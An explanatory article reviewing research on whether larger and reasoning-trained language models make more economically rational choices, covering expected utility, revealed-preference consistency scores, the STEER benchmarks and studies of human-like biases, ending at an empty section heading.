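# Model size, reasoning training and economic rationality in language models: choice tests compared with managing money

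## Economic rationality, model size and reasoning training

In the loosest sense economists use, a chooser is economically rational if all its choices fit the pursuit of one stable goal, whatever that goal is. The strictest sense requires it to always take the option that pays most on average. Economists have long tested people against such standards in small paid experiments, and in recent years researchers have put the same questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These choice tests consist of short, separate decisions with stated options, such as choosing between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30, or dividing a budget between two goods. Larger models, and models trained to reason before they answer, often come closer to the standards of rationality on these tests.

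Language models have also begun to handle money, in simulations and sometimes in the real world. In a money-management task, a model makes many linked decisions about cash, stock, prices or stakes, and is scored on how much money it has at the end. One example is Vending-Bench, which simulates a year of running a vending machine. If a larger or reasoning-trained model chooses better between stated gambles, will it also manage money better?

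There is some evidence that people who make more consistent choices also manage money better. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budget decisions each and measured how far each person's choices contradicted one another. They then compared consistency with household wealth, which they regarded as a hard test because wealth results from countless decisions made over years. After adjustment for income, education and family circumstances, one standard deviation more consistency was associated with 15 to 19 percent more wealth. This correlation among people may not hold for language models. A person probably brings much the same care and numeracy to a laboratory budget and to a mortgage, but a model may have become good at budget tests in a way that doesn't help it manage money.

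### Expected value and expected utility

The simplest standard is expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. At p = 60%, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = $22 on average, so an agent that maximises expected value takes it. At p = 40%, the gamble is worth $18, so the agent takes the sure $20. This agent is indifferent to risk. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, call it *economicus* and compare language models against it. The standard appeals to experimenters because every question has one right answer unless the options tie.

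Maximising expected money is a poor description of sensible behaviour when the stakes are large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells a 1738 example from Daniel Bernoulli, in which a ticket costing 9,000 ducats has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 on average, but Bernoulli thought buying it was sensible for a rich man and foolish for a pauper, because each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many. Suppose every doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person. Then someone with a million ducats gains slightly by buying the ticket. Someone with 10,000 should refuse, because they would end up with either 21,000 or 1,000, which on this scale is equivalent to having about 4,600 for certain.

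Expected utility builds this in. It replaces each payoff by its utility, a number for how much the outcome is worth to the agent, and then averages as before:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the act) × (utility of the outcome)

Because of this flexibility, a single choice can hardly ever be wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, the chance of rain is 60%. If a walker values being dry without an umbrella at 10, dry with one at 5 and wet at 0, taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5 and leaving it 4. If the values are 8, 4 and 2, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. An observer who sees only the choice doesn't know which values the walker holds, and so cannot call it a mistake.

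What an observer can check is whether many choices hang together. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences between gambles fit some utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, turned each axiom into questions for language models:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two options, if only to call them equal. The experimenters ask each question twice with the options swapped, and count a failure if the answer depends on the order.
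- **Transitivity:** an agent that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. The model compares all three pairs, and a circle counts as a failure.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The experimenters offer the $30-or-$10 gamble against a sure $20, raise p from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and look for a single switch from one option to the other.
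- **Independence:** mixing the same third prospect into both options does not reverse the preference. A model that prefers $30 to $20 should still prefer the $30 side when both sides carry a 33% chance of $10 instead.

These tests only approximate the axioms. The prompt for the continuity and independence questions instructs the model to maximise its monetary gain, so a model that follows instructions and multiplies correctly will pass whether or not it has preferences of its own. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that a finite list of questions cannot strictly refute continuity; the single switch is a related property that is easier to observe. The measure of completeness also varies between experiments. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scores it as the probability that the model's answer is one of the options on the menu, which is a much easier test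 than giving the same answer whichever order the options appear in.

### Consistency: GARP and the CCEI

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires only data on purchases at different prices, not utilities or probabilities. It tests whether one stable set of preferences could explain all the purchases. If a chooser buys bundle A when bundle B would have cost no more, it reveals that it likes A at least as well as B. If B would have cost less, it reveals a strict preference for A, since it could have had B and money left over. The purchases violate GARP if they show that A ranks at least as high as B, directly or through a chain of other purchases, but the chooser buys B when A would have cost less.

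Suppose two goods cost 1 and 2, and a chooser with 10 to spend buys two units of the first and four of the second, written (2,4). The prices then change to 2 and 1, and the chooser spends another 10 on (4,2).

| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | (2,4) | 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 | 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 |
| (2,1) | (4,2) | 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 | 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8 |

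Both times, the chooser bought more of the more expensive good, even though the other bundle cost 2 less. The first purchase reveals a preference for (2,4) over (4,2) and the second reveals the opposite, so no stable preference can explain both.

GARP gives only a pass or a fail. The critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, gives a score between 0 and 1 by tightening what counts as a revealed preference. For a given factor e, A counts as preferred to B only if B would have cost no more than e times the money spent on A. The CCEI is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, both strict preferences remain as long as 10e is greater than 8, so the CCEI is 0.8. The Dutch adults averaged 0.881. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the same index to score the budget choices of an early ChatGPT model.

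A score of 0.8 on the Critical Cost Efficiency Index means that, for some utility function, no bundle costing less than 80% of the budget would have been better than the one the chooser bought. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues against also reading the score as showing that the chooser wasted 20% of its money. Waste presupposes a goal that the chooser could have reached for less money, and a chooser that violates GARP has no utility function to supply that goal.

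Echenique also shows that a higher CCEI doesn't necessarily mean steadier preferences. He imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who share the same two sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Both score 0.8, because the index depends on the worst contradiction in the data, not on how often it recurs. So a small difference in CCEI between two language models may not mean that one has steadier preferences.

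The more serious limit is that a chooser can get a perfect score while making very bad choices. For example, a chooser that always spends its whole budget of 10 on the first good buys ten units at prices (1,2) and five at prices (2,1). These choices are consistent because it could not have afforded ten units the second time, so its CCEI is 1. If the goods were bread and cheese, the choices could simply reflect a taste for bread. In the experiment of Choi and colleagues, however, the goods were points in two accounts, and a random draw with equal odds decided which account paid out. At prices (2,1), this chooser takes an even chance of five points when the same money would have bought an even chance of ten, which no attitude to risk can justify.

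The experimenters therefore call consistency necessary but not sufficient for good decisions. Because the two accounts are interchangeable, they added a second check, combining each person's choices with a copy in which the accounts were swapped and computing the CCEI again. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Andrews makes the corresponding point about language models, which could satisfy every axiom of expected utility even if their utility function and beliefs were dreadful.

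### Size, reasoning training and reasoning effort

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Scale means both the number of parameters and the amount of computation used in training, which usually rise together. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs more than four times the computation of one with 7 billion on the same text. Makers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, often put the parameter count in the name, as in Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3-32B from the Allen Institute for AI. Companies such as Google and Anthropic generally keep their models' parameter counts secret, so experimenters have to compare a company's cheaper and more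 expensive models, such as Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, and assume that the cheaper one is smaller.

After initial training on text, developers tune a conversational model for dialogue, using examples of good answers and human judgments of which answer is better. They train a reasoning model to work through steps before answering, mostly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the token sequences that led to correct answers more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes reinforcement learning in general as learning from sampled actions and rewards, without needing a full description of the environment.

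Developers often train a model to imitate worked examples before using reinforcement learning, and it is unclear which stage matters for economic choices. Ge and colleagues examined Olmo 3 after each stage of its later training. They saw no systematic effect from reinforcement learning, and they tentatively guess that imitating worked examples makes most of the difference.

Such training might raise scores on a choice test because working out that 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 is more than 20 is a short mathematics problem with a checkable answer. A model trained on many such problems may solve the gamble as another one of them, which would be a real improvement, but not in handling money.

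Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a reasoning model thinks before it answers or acts, without changing the trained network. The model may think for a few lines at a low setting and sometimes for many pages at a high one, which costs more and takes longer. Some models also let the user turn thinking off. More thinking does not guarantee that the model's choice will follow from it. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, a choice between receiving $20 and $30, it went back and forth about whether an AI can have preferences, settled on "Indifferent", and then answered $30.

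### From a model to an agent

Economists call anyone who makes decisions an agent, while AI engineers use the word for a model that acts through software. Rawat warns that the two fields' shared vocabulary causes persistent confusion.

To answer a single question, a model takes in text and returns text once. To turn the model into an agent, a developer adds a harness, which is software that describes the situation to the model, offers it tools (check the bank balance, email a supplier, change a price), carries out the action it selects, reports the result and prompts it for the next action. This loop may run hundreds or thousands of times. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the harness also has to provide some memory, perhaps a notebook file or a summary of earlier events. The final score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, since even a good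 model can fail to account for last month's orders if its notebook is bad.

The decisions are also linked, and this can reverse which choice is best. A bet that triples the stake half the time and loses it otherwise has an expected value of 1.5 times the stake, so accepting it is the right answer on a choice test scored by expected value. If an agent is offered the bet ten times in a row and can stake as much of its money as it likes, staking everything every time maximises the expected final sum, at about 58 times the starting money, but leaves the agent with nothing in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Few people would call that good management. The arithmetic is no harder than before, but the agent has to notice that each stake affects how much it can stake later.

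A choice test also gives the model the options and the odds, while an agent running a shop has to find out what customers will pay, which suppliers are honest and whether it needs to make a decision that day.

### Three comparisons

Claims that "better models are more rational" rest on three different comparisons, which are easy to confuse.

Comparing a small and a large model from the same family gives the best evidence about scale, provided the maker trained both the same way. Olmo-3-7B-Think and Olmo-3-32B-Think come close to meeting this condition. The evidence is weaker when the parameter counts are secret or the maker trained the small model to imitate the large one. Andrews cites Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models largely satisfy the expected-utility axioms, but also cites later tests by Ajayi and colleagues that found considerable incoherence. He regards the strength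 of Mazeika and colleagues' finding as contested.

Comparing older models with newer ones shows that models have improved, as Hagendorff and colleagues found for departures from rational choice, but it gives almost no evidence of why. The generations may differ in size, training text, reasoning training and practice with tools, and the newer models' training text may include published versions of the test.

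Researchers can test the effect of reasoning in two ways. Comparing a conversational model and a reasoning model built on the same base, such as Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Think, shows the full effect of reasoning training at a fixed size. Switching thinking on and off in a single model, as Tak and colleagues did with Qwen3, shows what thinking before answering adds in a model that already has that training. Varying the effort setting is a finer-grained version of the second test.

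Actual experiments often mix these factors. Ge and colleagues matched commercial reasoning models of 2025 with conversational counterparts, but their OpenAI pair, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, also differs by a generation, and their Google pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, probably also differs in size. Their pairs of open models are therefore better evidence about causes. The problem is worse in money-management tasks. Each run, meaning one complete attempt at the task, is long and expensive, so researchers tend to test whatever models are current, a few times each, and seldom include a matched pair.

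It is even harder to establish transfer, where a gain on one kind of task brings a gain on the other. The clearest evidence would come from testing a matched pair of models on both a choice test and a money-management task, with the harness and effort setting held fixed.

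## Early tests of model size: GPT's budget choices and the STEER benchmark

The claim that better language models choose more rationally goes back to two studies from 2023 and 2024. Chen and colleagues gave one model a series of budget decisions. No single answer could be wrong, so they measured how consistent the choices were with each other, and found the model more consistent than people. The STEER benchmark instead measured accuracy, testing fourteen models on multiple-choice questions with right answers, and the larger models generally scored higher.

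### GPT-3.5 divides a budget

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT. In each decision, the model divided 100 points between two goods, whose prices changed from round to round. In the first of four versions, which tested choices under risk, the goods were two assets with equal odds of being the only one to pay out. The other versions used money today and money in a month; money for the model and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. Each series of 25 decisions gave one CCEI score. The researchers ran every version 100 times and recruited 347 Americans for comparison.

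| Domain | People | GPT | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, menu of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the standard wording, between 81 and 95 of the 100 series in each domain contained no contradiction. Chance doesn't explain this, because when the experimenters simulated choosers that divided their points at random, 99.9% of them contradicted themselves. Still, GPT's lead over people is small, and the 100 series are repeats by one model rather than the choices of 100 different subjects.

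A chooser that always buys the same good also has a perfect CCEI, so Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT bought relatively less of a good as its relative price rose. A correlation of −1 would mean that it always did. GPT averaged between −0.95 and −0.99 in the four domains, and people between −0.67 and −0.83. However, a chooser that spends 50 points on each good whatever the prices would also pass both checks. Its CCEI would be 1, and its correlation would be −1 because 50 points buy less of a good when it costs more. GPT seems not to have followed this rule, since the experimenters' estimates of its preferences imply that it moved points towards the cheaper good.

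This consistency depended heavily on the wording. The standard prompt gave what each point would buy, for example $0.80 per point in Asset A. The reworded prompt gave the number of points needed for one unit, for example 1.25 points for $1. The two offers are equivalent, and GPT answered the experimenters' comprehension questions correctly under both wordings, but its choices were much less consistent under the second. In the social domain, it tended to buy more of a good as its price rose. Replacing the free division of points with a menu of 11 possible divisions also lowered the scores. These changes made people less consistent too, but to a smaller degree.

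Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT fell back on common phrases like "50-50 split" when the wording was unfamiliar. This can only be part of the explanation, because an even split of points in every round would have kept the CCEI at 1. It is hard to believe that GPT has one stable set of preferences if reversing the units in which prices are stated changes what it buys.

Chen and colleagues published the experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2023, with a title referring to the "emergence" of rationality. But they did not test a smaller or older model, so their results cannot show whether consistency emerges with size.

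### How STEER works

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divides rational decision-making into 64 "elements", each a skill for which some answer counts as correct. The elements fall into four groups: foundations such as arithmetic, probability and logic; decisions by a single agent; decisions that depend on what other agents do; and decisions on behalf of a group, such as running a vote or an auction.

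Many elements build on others. For instance, one way to solve a game is to cross out every action that is never worth taking, then repeat with what remains. To do this, a model has to read a table of payoffs, understand what the opponent believes, choose the best reply to a given move and rank payoffs consistently. The experimenters drew these links as a graph, so that users can trace a model's failure at an advanced skill back to the simpler skills it depends on.

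For each element, the experimenters wrote templates, consisting of instructions and an example question, and had GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, produce variations. The templates differed in subject, such as finance or medicine, and in difficulty, expressed as school grades. This gave 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 49 of the elements. Two people checked a tenth of the questions and judged 98.5% of those valid.

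GPT-4 Turbo therefore wrote most of the questions in a benchmark on which it later scored highest. This may not have given it much of an advantage. In *STEER-ME*, a follow-up on microeconomics, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) found that having Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the questions instead of OpenAI's GPT-4o did not change how well models performed.

Every question has exactly one correct option. Because the number of options varies, the experimenters report a normalised accuracy, on which 0 is as good as guessing, 1 is perfect and a negative score is worse than guessing. A "report card" collects these scores for the elements, subjects and grades the user selects. The experimenters deliberately provide no official overall ranking, because some users may want a model without human biases and others may want one that reproduces them, to stand in for people in experiments.

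Transitivity is an easy element. In the sample question, you prefer tennis to running and running to swimming, so the correct answer is that you prefer tennis to swimming.

One hard element is best response, which means choosing the action with the highest payoff given the other side's action. In the sample question, your company and its only competitor each decide whether to spend on marketing. The first number in each cell is your payoff.

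| | Competitor spends | Competitor doesn't spend |
|---|---|---|
| You spend | (5, 5) | (10, 0) |
| You don't spend | (0, 10) | (3, 3) |

Since the competitor has decided not to spend much, the correct choice is to spend, because 10 is more than 3. GPT-4 Turbo scored −0.12 on this element and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored −0.21, both worse than guessing. The arithmetic is trivial, so the models probably had trouble reading the table.

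### Consistency tests and right-answer tests

The budget experiment is a consistency test, which a model fails only if its choices contradict one another. Most of STEER is a right-answer test, where the experimenters check the model's answers against a key.

Tak and colleagues tested transitivity by having models choose between options themselves. STEER's sample question, about tennis, is also called a test of transitivity, but it states the preferences, so the model only has to draw the conclusion. A model with no preferences, or with circular ones, could answer correctly every time.

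In another sample question, one job pays $75,972 and the other pays $69,183 with a 55.34% chance of a $15,882 bonus. The task is to choose the job with the higher expected salary, which is the second, at about $77,972. A cautious person might sensibly prefer the first. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that indifference to risk isn't right for every circumstance, and say they adopted it as a simple reference point.

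A few elements of STEER are closer to consistency tests. In one, the model chooses between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, and then between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so under the independence axiom, anyone who prefers the $30 option in the first pair should also prefer it in the second. Many people switch to the $45 option, which psychologists call the certainty effect.

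Larger models should do better on tests with right answers, since they are usually better at mathematics and at following complicated questions. There is less reason to expect them to be more consistent, since even a small model could choose consistently by following a simple rule, such as splitting the points evenly.

### What size added in STEER

The fourteen models ranged from 7 billion parameters to GPT-4 Turbo, whose size OpenAI has not published. The best evidence about size comes from the open families, where the same maker released several versions. These are the normalised scores on the whole benchmark, without any help from the prompt:

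| Family | 7 billion | 13 billion | 40 to 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.38 | −0.27 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 | −0.43 | −0.30 | 0.29 |
| Falcon | −0.37 | – | 0.08 |
| Falcon-Instruct | −0.31 | – | 0.13 |

Scores rose with model size in every family, and no model under 40 billion parameters reliably beat guessing. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 0.33 (64% of answers correct), followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.31.

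The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chose the correct answer only 9% of the time, much less often than random guessing would. Models with negative scores may often have failed to name any of the options. Raman and colleagues describe this problem in *STEER-ME* and correct for it by counting only the probability that a model gives to valid answers. Part of the apparent gain in rationality between 7 and 70 billion parameters may therefore be a gain in the ability to name a valid option.

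Size also had little effect on the hardest material. On the foundations, GPT-4 Turbo scored about three quarters of the way from guessing to a perfect score. In grades 3 and 4 it scored about halfway, and from grade 9 upwards, where many questions involve strategic games, it did no better than guessing. It scored 0.07 on questions that required repeatedly eliminating bad actions. Its ability to maximise expected utility varied by subject and was least reliable when the options were medical treatments.

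Every model did better overall when asked to explain its reasoning, mostly on the easier questions and on biases about chance. GPT-4 Turbo's score for avoiding the certainty effect rose from 0.08 to 0.51, and its score on the corresponding test with losses rose from 0.39 to 0.87. Its training was the same in both conditions, so it could already do much of this work but often didn't when it had to answer at once. Reasoning training makes models work through the steps by default.

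All models also improved when the prompt included up to three worked examples, but performance got worse with four or more. Many had scored below random guessing without examples, and their improvement fits the suspicion that small models had trouble with the format.

### Later tests with right answers

*STEER-ME* applies the same method to supply and demand, with questions such as how much a firm should produce or how a tax changes prices. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models and concluded that size alone does not predict success, because even most of the large ones did badly on some elements. However, on questions about the benefits that buyers and sellers get from a market, the full-sized commercial models generally did well, while their smaller versions often failed.

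OpenAI's first publicly available reasoning model, o1-preview, was the clear exception to the uneven results. It was the most accurate model on all 13 elements the experimenters tested it on. It scored high on profit maximisation, where every other model scored close to chance. It was also the only commercial model that could consistently work out the loss a monopoly causes, which mainly requires calculating the area of a triangle.

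This was early evidence that reasoning training helps on right-answer tests, but weak evidence of how much it helps. The experimenters had no conversational model built on the same base as o1-preview to compare it with, and because of budget limits, they tested it on only 13 elements, compared with 35 for the other commercial models. They also tested the other models with the answer options hidden until after the model had reasoned, but couldn't do this with o1-preview, which reasons again as soon as it sees the options. Hiding the options cut GPT-4o's accuracy on profit maximisation from 33% to 27%, barely above guessing, because it had been trying each option in the formula instead of solving the problem.

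*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, Tsinghua University, 2025) reports a strong positive correlation between size and rationality across 20 models from 2022 to 2024, though the researchers had to use estimates of size for most of the commercial models. In strategic games, models with 13 billion parameters generally beat those with 7 billion, but most models did worse than people. Google's text-bison scored highest in these games, with 0.78 against 0.72 for people. It beat GPT-4, which the researchers estimated was about five times larger.

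Zhou and colleagues' overall score also combines tasks as different as logic puzzles and questionnaires on which a model rates how often it examines its own feelings. On the risk questionnaires, they count less risk-taking as more rational, whereas STEER rewards indifference to risk. If larger models are more cautious, they could therefore score higher on Zhou and colleagues' benchmark but lower on STEER.

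### A later test of consistency

The pattern is less clear when the questions have no single correct answer. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, tested 20 open models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3. The models chose between pairs of gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer, without letting it reason first. They then checked for violations of transitivity, in which preferences form a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

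Song and colleagues found no consistent relationship between parameter count and the number of circles. Among the Llama 2 base models, circles became more common with size, from 5 in 300 possible cases at 7 billion parameters to 28 at 13 billion and 32 at 70 billion. The 7-billion-parameter chat version produced none, but a model that always took the larger prize would also produce none. The one sign that size helps came from stricter versions of the test, based on preferences a model holds with at least 75% or 90% probability. Only two models in the main comparison ever passed these versions, and both were 70-billion-parameter Llama models tuned to follow instructions.

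Wording mattered here as well, with models choosing more consistently when the odds appeared as percentages than as fractions. Showing models a record of their past choices had a larger effect. When the experimenters showed twelve of the models, all with 27 billion parameters or fewer, their ten most recent choices, all twelve became less consistent. On average, they passed the basic test in 11 of 30 conditions, down from 23 without the record. A model that runs a shop constantly has to work from a record of its earlier decisions.

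## Larger models on questions about preferences and questions about beliefs

The STEER results suggest that larger models are more rational, at least when questions have right answers. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against a general rule. The larger and newer models it tested gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as which of two events is more likely. But they gave fewer rational answers to questions about preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble, and often made the same mistakes as people.

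### Sixteen questions for twelve models

The sixteen questions come from psychology experiments in which most people give an answer that economic theory counts as irrational. Six concern preferences, where the standard of rationality is expected utility. Ten concern beliefs, where the standard is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The researchers chose three models from each of four families:

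| Family | Newer, larger | Newer, smaller | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 2 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 70B |

The models date from 2023 and 2024, except for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which came out in 2022. None is a reasoning model, and all are now several generations old. Each model answered each question 100 times. The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (irrational in the way most people's answers are) or neither.

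Only the Llama pairs come close to separating the effect of size from other differences between models. Llama 3 8B and 70B have similar designs and training data, and Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the same size. GPT-4o is a questionable choice for the smaller model in its pair, because OpenAI has not published its size and it scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on a broad test of knowledge. Claude 3 Opus is newer than Claude 2 and, by unofficial estimates, has about five times as many parameters, so comparing them does not separate the effect of size from that of age.

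The answer format required each model to state its choice first and explain it afterwards, in under 50 words. Models in STEER did better when the prompt asked for their reasoning, so a format that put the reasoning first might have changed the results here too.

### The paired gamble

In the first half of one question, you have received $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second half, you have received $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The descriptions differ, but the final amounts are the same in both halves. The sure option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000.

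Most people take the sure option in the first half and gamble in the second. Expected utility depends on what the agent ends up with, so if u is the utility function, preferring the sure option in the first half means that

u(1,500) > ½ u(1,000) + ½ u(2,000)

Preferring the gamble in the second half means the opposite, with the same numbers. No utility function can satisfy both.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who published the question in 1979, explained the switch with prospect theory. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Losing $1,000 feels less than twice as bad as losing $500, so an even chance of losing $1,000 seems better than a certain loss of $500.

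GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro switched in all 100 trials. Llama 3 70B took the sure option both times in every trial, which Bini and colleagues count as the rational answer.

Their scoring is stricter than expected utility requires. Gambling both times is consistent for an agent that likes risk, but they class it as neither rational nor human-like. The options also have the same expected value, so an expected-value maximiser is indifferent and can switch without contradicting itself. A model that switches 100 times out of 100 is clearly responding to the description, but switching doesn't lower its average payoff.

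### What size did to preferences

The table gives the percentage of rational answers, then of human-like answers, for the four larger models. Where the two don't add up to 100, the remaining answers were neither.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired gamble | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| Even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | 100 / 0 | 34 / 66 | 12 / 88 | 100 / 0 |
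| 0.1% chance of $5,000 or a sure $5, first as gains and then as losses | 92 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Five-minute drive to save $5 on a cheap or an expensive item | 19 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Bet on an urn with a known or an unknown mix of balls | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| $100 today or $110 tomorrow, then the same choice 30 days later | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 7 / 93 |

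The Claude family shows the trend most clearly. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Across all four families, size and age changed the chance of each kind of answer by these numbers of percentage points:

| Comparison | Rational, preferences | Human-like, preferences | Rational, beliefs | Human-like, beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
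| Larger against smaller | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |
| Newer against older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 22-point rise in human-like preferences with size. So larger models were less rational about preferences, but it is less certain that they were more human-like. Claude 3 Haiku answered three of the six preference questions mostly rationally and three mostly like people. Claude 3 Opus answered none rationally, four mostly like people, and two in neither way. Six questions are also a small sample, however many times each model answers them.

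Three of the six also leave an expected-value maximiser indifferent between the options. Two are the paired gamble and the 0.1% chance of $5,000, which has an expected value of exactly $5. The third is the urn question, where one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holds 100 in an unknown mix. You choose an urn and win $20 if you draw red, then choose again and win $20 if you draw black. Most people pick the known urn both times. If they did so the first time because they expected fewer than 50 red balls in the unknown urn, they should prefer that urn for black. But an agent that considers red and black equally likely in both urns is indifferent, so always picking the known urn doesn't lower its expected winnings.

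On these three questions, a model may calculate correctly and still give the human-like answer to break the tie. Human-like answers to the other three are harder to justify. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, usually refused a bet worth $5 on average, although a cautious enough agent could refuse it and still be maximizing expected utility.

### What size did to beliefs

On the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each gave mostly rational answers to eight questions, and Llama 3 70B to five. In one of the questions, a large hospital has about 45 births a day and a small one about 15, and the model has to identify which has more days when over 60% of the babies are boys. The answer is the small hospital, because percentages vary more in small samples.

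Many of these puzzles have been in print with their solutions since the 1970s, so larger models may have memorised more of them. A forecasting experiment avoids this problem because the researchers generated the data at random. Each value in a series was a fixed fraction of the previous value plus noise. A model received a chart of 40 values and forecast the next two, then received one more value and forecast again, for five rounds. If the fraction is 0.2 and the last value was 50, the best forecast for the next value is 10. A forecaster that estimates the fraction at 0.6 will forecast 30.

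The three smaller models that could read charts overestimated the fraction, especially when it was low, as people do. The three larger ones came close to the true value, but they also overestimated it when they forecast five steps ahead. Telling them the form of the equation made their forecasts worse, although it had made no difference to people. Such mistakes would lose money for anyone using a model to predict next week's sales or the result of a football match.

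### Choosing stocks from a chart

In another experiment, the six models that could read charts saw a year of prices for each of 1,000 stocks and decided how much of a 1,000-unit endowment to invest. Earlier research had found that people invest more when the eye-catching days on the chart are good ones. Bini and colleagues report that the larger models' investments depended more on this visual salience than the smaller models', which they see as the same shift towards human-like preferences.

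In Bini and colleagues' estimates, the smaller GPT and Gemini models invested less in stocks whose good days stood out, whereas people tend to invest more. This negative effect was weaker in the larger GPT and Gemini models. Only Claude 3 Opus clearly followed the human pattern, and only on one of the two measures of salience. Bini and colleagues argue that investing against salience is rational because other investors will have overpriced those stocks. They may be right, but a model that ignores how striking a chart looks is not behaving much like a person. The larger GPT and Claude models also relied less than the smaller ones on a measure of the stock's appeal under prospect theory.

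### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases by adding one sentence to the prompt telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by an average of 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs across the twelve models. These gains are small, given that the larger models gave mostly human-like answers to at least half of the preference questions.

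Longer instructions did not help. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility made no significant difference, perhaps because the models still had to state their choice first. Adding a summary of prospect theory and an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes reduced rational answers on three gambling questions by 29 points compared with the single sentence.

A possible reason is that models copy the behaviour they read about, even when the text calls it a bias. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) showed GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 the abstracts of three reviews of loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The reviews estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The more loss aversion a review reported, the more the models showed in their choices. The prompt told the models to answer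 using only the text provided, which encourages copying, but Bini and colleagues' summary seems to have had a similar effect despite the instruction to avoid the mistakes.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also invented two currencies of equal value and told the models that people preferred one of them. The models favoured that currency, but less as choosing it became more expensive. This fits the suspicion that models give human-like answers most often when doing so costs little.

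### Does human feedback explain the split?

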